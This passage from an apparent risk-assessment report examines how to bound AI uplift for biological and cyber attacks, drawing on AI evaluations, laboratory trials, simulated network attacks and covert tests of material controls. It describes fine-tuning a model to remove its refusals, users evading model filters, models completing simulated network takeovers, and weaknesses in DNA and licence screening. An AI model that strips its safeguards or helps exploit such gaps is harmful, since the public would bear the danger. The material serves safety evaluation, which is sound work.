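| 2 | A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Two of Anthropic's weaker models | Data labels suggesting that the group had virus samples | Whether the planned experiments took place |
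| 3 | A reseller's customer writing for a state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5, with filters on | The application's own account of high-containment facilities and live viruses | Whether the work was funded or done |
| 4 | A state-supported researcher designing molecules based on venoms | Claude, largely unblocked | None reported; the work was computational | Whether anyone made the molecules |
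| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Claude, largely unblocked | None reported; the work was computational | Whether anyone made the toxins |

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and, in most cases, the specific agents. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Most of the work had a plausible medical or public-health purpose, since research on how a virus might become more dangerous can also help detect a natural outbreak early. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation, such as commercial or official secrecy.

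The second case is the most informative about whether capability and materials are found together. Anthropic describes it as evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop both the know-how and the biological materials for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Anthropic also says that the research plan was at a very early stage, and it infers physical access from the labels on data. The group may well have had the samples, but labels are weaker evidence than an inspection or an inventory. Anthropic estimated that its models gave mainly clerical help, because the filters on its stronger models had confined the researcher to weaker ones. Most of the capability therefore came from the scientist's own training.

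In the third case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful. The speed of the drafting shows that AI can save an expert time, but not that the laboratory could do anything it could not do before.

None of the five cases documents a user who had a leading model without filters, the necessary materials and an intention to cause harm. In several, though, scientists with probable or claimed access to laboratories evaded restrictions to get help from AI. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the reseller was back within days. This evasion counts against the idea that experts have no use for these systems, but it does not show that the systems make experts more dangerous.

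The cases cannot show how often such cases occur, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's reading of the conversations, which only it can see. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for restricting advanced biological capabilities to vetted users, a policy it already favoured. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

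An assessor could reasonably set P(M given C) close to 1 for a scenario about a state programme, based on this evidence and the history of Biopreparat. The cases don't help estimate it for the two graduates in the running example, because none of the users was a novice.

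## Testing the capability half

An assessor can test capability more directly than access to materials, because a developer has its own model and can pay people to use it. The tests range from sets of questions that only the model answers to trials in which novices work in a laboratory for two months. In every test, the organisers provide something that an attacker would have to find or do alone, so the results don't measure how hard that part is.

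| Test | What the organisers supply | What the test therefore cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Clear questions written by experts | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
| Expert probing | A specialist who asks good questions and notices wrong answers | What a user without that training would get |
| Written-plan trials | A goal, paid time, the internet and a model without safeguards | Whether anyone could get the materials and carry out the plan |
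| Laboratory trials | Premises, equipment, substances and a list of tasks | Whether people could set up the laboratory and turn the tasks into one project |

The easier tests are most useful when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer questions about virology is unlikely to guide a beginner through virology work, but one that answers them all may still be little help in a laboratory. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic calls these easier tests "rule-out" evaluations. A "rule-in" evaluation has to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and usually needs human volunteers.

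A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers did not try hard to bring that capability out. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include giving the model tools, rewording the questions or removing its refusals. Someone else may always find a better method, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

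Poor elicitation can make a test underestimate capability, and then assuming that everyone has the materials no longer guarantees an upper bound on the share of people who have both. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with a model in a test, that 15% would succeed if they used it well, and that half of that 15% have the materials. An assessor who assumes everyone has the materials and relies on the test will report 5%, but the true share with both is 7.5%.

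### Question sets

Question sets are cheap, and a developer can give the same one to every new model, but most are now too easy for current models. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on the public biology sets in early 2023 and have since clearly overtaken them. Once every new model passes a set, developers can no longer use it to rule out dangerous capability.

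Different question sets can also give conflicting results. Even Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on the virology test with images. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold for concern was a model matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put little weight on that result because the human graders' marking was not very reliable.

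The score also depends on how many attempts the testers count. On unusual questions about harmless biology, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when the testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That reasoning is weaker if the attacker has materials and can test some of the answers. An assessor who assumes the materials are present should therefore count more than one attempt, though probably not 30. Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on two longer virology tasks, which the model did with software tools. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on these. A score below 0.5 would have ruled out the capability, and one above 0.8 would have ruled it in.

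None of these scores involves a user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some novices had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

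The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices lowered the models' performance, perhaps by asking the wrong questions or overruling correct answers. A trial with volunteers can therefore understate what a more practised user would get from the same model, and testing the model alone can overstate what a beginner would get.

### Expert probing

In expert probing, or red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker and talks to the model at length. Deloitte specialists spent three days testing Claude Opus 4, in both its normal version and one without safeguards. Anthropic asked them to report whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but set no numerical threshold.

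A specialist can follow up a vague answer and recognise a dangerous one, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. Those same abilities make the result hard to apply to novices. The Deloitte team spotted the model's critical errors because they knew enough to do so. A novice might follow the flawed advice and fail, so the model could be less dangerous with a novice than it was with the specialists.

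When the attacker is assumed to be an expert, the tester resembles the attacker much more closely. Anthropic had one bioengineering and biosecurity expert spend two days asking Claude Opus 4 for help with ideas and designs. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree. This is one person's opinion, and James Zhang's taxonomy paper warns that such results depend heavily on who does the testing and what resources they have.

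### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training.

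They first defined the attacker, a technically skilled group with good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could not build such a model from nothing but could do a lot of extra training on one. The researchers then played this group in two stages:

- They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general ability.
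- They trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser, and at hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3, OpenAI's own closed model, by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was good at written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had not refused those tasks.

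OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. If gpt-oss at its most dangerous was no more capable than o3, it was below the threshold too. The argument therefore depends on where the threshold lies and how close o3 was to it.

METR, which reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was the test of finding errors in protocols, so a model's score on that test seemed especially important to its rating. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it judges holistically, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Without them, outsiders cannot check that o3 was below the High threshold, though they can see that gpt-oss scored about the same as o3.

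METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but METR said its conclusions did not change. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria, only partly addressed. Work on one of the five revealed that an early version of the protocol test had overestimated the models' performance.

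Despite its title, the study does not establish a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a determined attacker might do better, including using more varied training data, using more elaborate tools, and restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR also described a case outside the scope of the review, in which a biology start-up with a larger budget retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result. The two graduates in the running example could then download a better model than the one OpenAI tested, without any of the skills the assumed attacker needed.

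The comparison with other open models overstates how much gpt-oss adds to the risk, because the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss and its rivals looked weaker than they could have been. Even so, on most of the biology tests some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. In August 2025 they wrote that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The ICLR 2026 version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, no longer mentions the decision in its abstract and describes the net new harm as "limited".

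These results compare one model with its competitors in mid-2025. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology before gpt-oss came out. According to James Zhang, by December 2025 an open model from DeepSeek was outscoring GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model than o3, on many reasoning benchmarks. The change is even clearer in hacking, where neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, but by April 2026 a model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on its own. An assessor can reuse OpenAI's method for a new open model, but can't assume that its finding of a small marginal risk still holds.

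### Written plans

Anthropic's two-day trial tested whether novices could use a model's answers to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, and Deloitte graded their plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covered seven developers in July of that year, listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
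|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a raw gain of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

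The small groups support that caution. If ±13 is the standard deviation among the nine participants in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 threshold. If the ± figures describe the uncertainty of the averages, the interval is wider. Either way, a second trial could easily have put the same model on the other side of the threshold.

The upper threshold had a different problem, because no result could have reached it. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had scored perfectly, the ratio would have been 4 and the gain 0.75, both below the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open. Developers can avoid this by choosing a task hard enough that the control group scores close to zero, or by setting thresholds after a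 pilot has measured the control group's performance.

A plan can score well on most steps and still contain one of the critical failures that all participants ran into, so the average score may exaggerate how close they came to a workable plan. But the participants had only two days, and an attacker with six months could check a plan, find some of the mistakes and ask again.

Anthropic calls written trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. To be conservative, it still applied much the same threshold to them as it would to real-world uplift.

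### Laboratory work

A laboratory trial tests whether people can do the work, not just describe it. In 2024, Anthropic ran one in which eight people attempted basic protocols. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The trial had little chance of detecting a difference because it had so few people and nearly all of them could do the tasks.

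*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block sensitive answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

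The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that analysis leaves out everyone who gave up, and it was one of several comparisons.

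#### A result that already assumes the materials

Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory with the necessary substances in stock, so the trial did not test whether novices could get the materials or set up the premises. The 5.2% and 6.6% estimates are conditional on having both already. They correspond to the laboratory success rate in Righetti's model, not to the share of novices who could complete the whole process. Righetti co-authored the trial.

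The participants had to work out which items the tasks required from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the right items about as often as those without it, because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong substances. However, a trial that supplies the materials will miss any uplift from AI helping people to obtain them.

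#### Why it neither shows uplift nor rules it out

Nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and their sample was large enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and at the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

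After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. This is moderate evidence that AI helped a little, but the researchers chose these analyses after seeing how few people had finished.

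The upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large effect unlikely for these models, users and kinds of task. Righetti's scenario, in which AI raises the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11%, would require an effect well above that limit. The trial does not contradict the scenario, which describes more capable AI than the volunteers had, but it does show that the models of mid-2025 probably did not have that effect on beginners.

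Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because participants may not have gotten the most out of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is largely visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. However, people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so the researchers could not show that heavier use alone would have helped.

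AI made novices about four times as accurate in the computer-based trial, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful in this laboratory trial. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, an assessor who used the first figure to estimate laboratory uplift would probably overstate it for models of that generation.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models available to participants in the 2025 trial, as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Better models might give fewer wrong sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles the trial found, but they might help less with manual skill. A developer that needs an estimate for a current model has to extrapolate from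 the 2025 result, and can't assume that the model's effect falls below that result's upper limit.

#### A trial for the two graduates

The participants in the trial resemble the running example in some respects. Most were undergraduates, half were studying biological sciences, and they used capable models without filters. But they worked alone for at most 156 hours. Two people working full time for six months would have about 2,000 hours between them and could divide the tasks and correct each other's mistakes.

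A closer test would recruit pairs of science graduates, give them a harmless substitute for the restricted input, and let them buy everything else within a budget. They would use one fixed model without safeguards, on their own computer. A second set of pairs would get the same substitute and budget, with only the internet for help. Organisers would need enough pairs to detect a difference between the two groups, which would be very expensive at six months per pair. A cheaper compromise is to test the steps that most people fail and report the result as an estimate for those steps alone.

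### Simulated network attacks

Cyber tests can carry out far more of an attack, because a simulated network behaves much like a real one and the model doesn't have to do any physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, and a model earns partial credit for each of nine milestones.

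In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

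AISI describes the ranges used in these attempts as small company networks to which the attacker has already gained initial access. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. The test therefore combines capability with access and also removes most of the chance of discovery.

The success rate against real companies could be much lower than the rate on the range. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gets into one company network in ten, that defenders miss one intrusion in five, and that the model completes 60% of the attacks they miss. The overall success rate is then 1.2%, a fiftieth of the rate on the range. The true figures would vary greatly between targets, and a model that can also break in would raise the share of networks entered. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly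 defended and vulnerable systems once someone has gained access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A real attacker also gets fewer tries than a tester. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought making so many tries might be feasible for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

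In other respects the range results are probably too low. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Attackers with more money could let the model run longer. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and it says this understates what they can do.

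Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap enough that the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, though the newer version's success on the second range suggests a real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics made a similar comparison across several benchmarks and argued that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had claimed.

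AISI expects ranges without defences to become too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It is developing new ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, which would test whether a model can avoid detection as well as complete the attack.

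## Testing the materials half

Laboratory trials supply volunteers with equipment and substances, so they don't test whether an attacker could obtain the same things. An AI developer can do little to test this alone, because it has no right to inspect another company's stock, and placing test orders for dangerous materials without permission could be a crime. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, government auditors and historians.

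### Four kinds of evidence

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of legal controls | What sellers and holders must do, and who is exempt | Whether they do it | Anyone, from published rules |
| Inventory audit | Whether the stock matches the records | Whether someone could get the material elsewhere | The holder, or inspectors with legal powers |
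| Covert purchase test | Whether a tester could get through at the time | Whether a real attacker would do as well | Government auditors and regulators, or people with the authorities' permission |
| Record of past programmes | What real groups managed | What a similar group would manage today | Anyone, from open sources |

Reviewing the rules takes little effort and can show that a supposed barrier does not apply to the actor in the scenario. For example, a rule that covers only publicly funded laboratories does not stop two people spending their own savings. But a strict rule can be poorly enforced, and only a test can show whether the people who apply it catch anyone.

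The inventory audit matters most for the two science graduates in the running example, because one of them already works at the licensed site and doesn't need to buy the input. The assessor should ask how often the site counts its stock and whether the person counting is independent of the people who use the stock. These audits work better for sealed radioactive sources, which inspectors can count, than for living organisms, whose quantity changes as they grow.

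A covert purchase test needs legal authority and a plan for handling the material. GAO, the US audit office, tested the licensing of radioactive sources in 2007 at the request of a congressional subcommittee. In a later test, GAO refused the shipment on delivery, so the material went back to the sender and the investigators never held it.

### Three tests of radioactive-source licensing

GAO has now tested the same barrier three times. It warned in 2003 that weaknesses in licensing could let terrorists obtain radioactive material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with measures such as new guidance for licence examiners. The 2007 test checked whether these measures were enough. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that they were not, because the investigators obtained a genuine licence.

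In 2015 GAO submitted three licence applications. Regulators stopped two and granted the third. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, acknowledged in a blog post that GAO could then have received twice the quantity the licence allowed, enough to require additional security measures.

NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that the third test examined whether the regulators had fixed the weaknesses found in the first two, and that it also covered border checks. A seller shipped the material, and GAO put further details of the test only in a restricted version of its report.

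Each test led to changes or proposals. By 2016 the NRC had built systems to track sources and verify licences, but GAO found that these focused on the more dangerous quantities. After the 2022 test, GAO asked for immediate, stronger checks on lower-risk quantities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*, the NRC planned new rules by late 2023 but no immediate corrective action. NBC News, however, reported that the NRC was alerting manufacturers and speeding up the rule. GAO later asked Congress to require central tracking and stronger verification, and the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

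A single success disproves the claim that nobody could get the material, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. With one success in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO's investigators had also studied the licensing system for years, so a novice would probably do worse.

These tests matter to developers who leave radiological weapons out of their assessments because materials are hard to get. GAO has reported that dispersing even the lower-risk quantity could cost billions of dollars. The difficulty of getting materials is therefore a weaker reason to leave out radiological weapons than nuclear ones. A developer concerned only with mass deaths may still have a good reason to leave out radiological weapons based on severity.

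### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to get past a control and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the rate is p, the chance that all 60 attempts fail is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

If the true success rate were above about 5%, 60 straight failures would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit, as long as there are at least 20 or so attempts.

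| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The calculation treats every attempt as independent. Sixty copies of one order to one supplier are closer to a single attempt, because whatever stopped the first copy will probably stop the rest. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. If they all posed as companies, the result is only weak evidence about attempts by a university employee.

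If the attack requires the material, this upper limit can also apply to the whole attack, as long as the testers resemble the attackers and the attackers get only one try.

### An attacker who can try again

If each of 20 suppliers independently has a 5% chance of failing to stop a bad order, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that suppliers stop 95% of bad orders is accurate, but it does not put an upper limit on the risk from someone who can approach all of them.

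The 60 clean tests don't help much, since they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5% per supplier. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 20 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 1,170 attempts without a success.

Failures may not be independent, though. If all 20 suppliers use only the same screening software, they will tend to fail on the same orders, and the chance that at least one fails could be as low as 5%. If instead 19 suppliers stop every bad order and one stops none, the average failure rate is still 5%, but an attacker who tries all 20 is certain to succeed. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* similarly warns that one poorly regulated DNA supplier can defeat the system for everyone. An audit should therefore report its results by type of supplier and include companies outside the industry's own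 associations.

Trying again is also riskier for the attacker if suppliers report suspicious orders. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% chance that the authorities identify and stop the buyer. The chance of success across 20 suppliers then falls from 64% to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why an audit should record whether a supplier reported the order as well as whether it refused it.

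### Tests of gene-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA or RNA to order can screen both the genetic sequence and the customer. This screening has had fewer public tests than radioactive-source licensing. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a covert test, approved by the FBI, in which they placed orders with 38 suppliers and 36 filled them. The buyers were specialists who had designed the orders to test the screening, so the result shows what a skilled buyer could do at the time. An order also supplies only one of the inputs an attack needs.

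Researchers can test screening software without buying anything. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded the software. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, a much faster response than the NRC's. But a software test doesn't cover the customer checks, and a fix helps only the suppliers that install it.

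Until recently, US policy let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a submission by an advocacy group, said this had allowed dangerous gaps. It asked for outside audits and realistic tests of sequence and customer checks. An assessor should give a supplier's own declaration little weight, because it is evidence that the supplier has a policy but doesn't show how often its checks fail.

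The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030, according to its blog post *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026). If one supplier in ten still failed, a buyer who picked ten at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that did. A buyer who knew which suppliers were weak would need only one order. This helps explain why the funder also wants public information to leave attackers unsure where an order might get through. Auditors can publish overall results and give suppliers' names only to regulators.

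### Which screening rules bind

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Proposed regulation | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |

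US guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government later made screening a condition of federal funding. It reports that a presidential order in mid-2025 set that requirement aside and left the next step uncertain. An assessor who counted the 2024 rules as a maintained barrier would have been wrong within about a year.

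The new policy is stronger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report suspicious orders. NIST will test the software and the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

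The policy does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals. Two people using their own savings would therefore be screened only if their supplier chose to screen everyone. The policy also depends on NIST having the money to do its part, and a future administration can change it. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the rest of the market.

The European Commission described national screening rules as "divergent or absent" when it proposed the European Biotech Act. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says the Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for synthesis machines. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* confirms that Parliament and the Council of the EU must decide on the regulation jointly. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*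 reports that ministers have agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive, but that directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing and would not require anyone to screen DNA orders.

The UK government calls its guidance voluntary. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law, but this is weak evidence, and an assessor should not count a law that may never pass as a barrier.

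Before the new US policy appeared, Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This incentive would be strongest for companies with many American customers. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and concludes that screening in the US alone would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

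### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure can show

Licensing and screening would matter less if materials were useless to people without the skill to use them. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks caused no known casualties. In the first half of the 1990s, the sect had money, premises, staff and several years to work on biological weapons. Its chemical weapons killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo alone, so a lack of money or willingness cannot explain why its biological attacks failed.

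The sect seems to have lacked the skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues from several weapons programmes that expertise and good organisation matter more than materials. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who studied the sect for the Center for a New American Security in 2011, found that its rigid hierarchy helped it start a weapons programme but distorted the work. Because its leaders valued loyalty and secrecy, they drew on a smaller pool of talent, a problem that more money would not have solved.

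However, Aum is a poor test of materials without skill, because it's unclear whether the sect had usable materials. Later analysis of samples from one of its releases found a strain that does not normally cause disease in people. The sect also had some skill, since the head of its biological work had graduate training in biology. Choosing the wrong material may itself have been a failure of skill, so we can't tell from this case whether the sect was held back by its materials or its skill.

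People who worry about AI can argue that a good model would have helped the sect notice its mistakes. Sceptics can reply that a model cannot supply missing materials, and that Aum's leaders might have ignored unwelcome advice from software as they did from people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the sceptics, because novices using mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without them. But the sect's staff had more training and far more time than those volunteers, and newer models are stronger.

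Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most attempts come to nothing but one can be deadly. Statistics support their caution. If we treat the sect's biological attempts as one trial, because the same people ran them all, that single failure puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of similar groups at 95%. The case shows that money and premises don't guarantee success, but it can't show that a second well-funded group would fail.

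### Checking whether AI changes access

An audit done before a model's release measures what buyers could do without that model. To measure the model's effect, a government could repeat a purchase test with two groups of authorised testers who have the same time, budget and instructions, and give the model to only one group. If 5% of attempts succeed without AI, the organisers would need about 140 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 in each. By comparison, GAO made only three applications in 2015.

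Tests that don't involve a real purchase could reach these numbers more easily. Screening software can process thousands of sequences without anyone making the DNA. To test customer checks, a regulator could give its examiners a mixture of genuine and fictional applications, with some of the fictional ones prepared by testers using AI. It could then compare how many of each kind the examiners reject. No applicant would receive a licence. This exercise leaves out the later stages of a purchase, so organisers would still need a few full tests to see whether other checks make up for a weak one.

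AI can also affect access to materials by making them cheaper, without defeating a check. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tried over 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the ingredients for a harmless benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, about 40%. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the result may not carry over to other products. An assessor who had used last year's prices to rule out an actor with a small budget would need to check current prices.

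Joshua and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI agents and other technical advances had forced them to change their plans for DNA screening within six months, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. But screening may also improve, since they are supporting new software to counter AI-enabled evasion. Only a new test can show whether screening or the means of evading it has improved more.

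Ideally, authorised testers would get access to a model before its release, while the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. This matters most for an open-weight model, because if a test after release shows that the model helps people get past a barrier, only the regulator can respond, by strengthening the barrier. The assessor should also arrange another test whenever a much more capable model comes out, or when the rules or the screening software change.

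Results from before and after such a change belong in separate calculations. Suppose that 60 attempts failed before a model's release and 20 more failed afterwards, with testers using the model. The 20 later attempts give an upper limit of 14% on the success rate for buyers who have the model. Pooling all 80 would lower that limit to about 4%, but the first 60 attempts were made without the model.

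## Turning the bound into a decision

An assessor who has tested both halves still has to decide what to do about the model. One way is to start from the worst case and relax it only where there is evidence:

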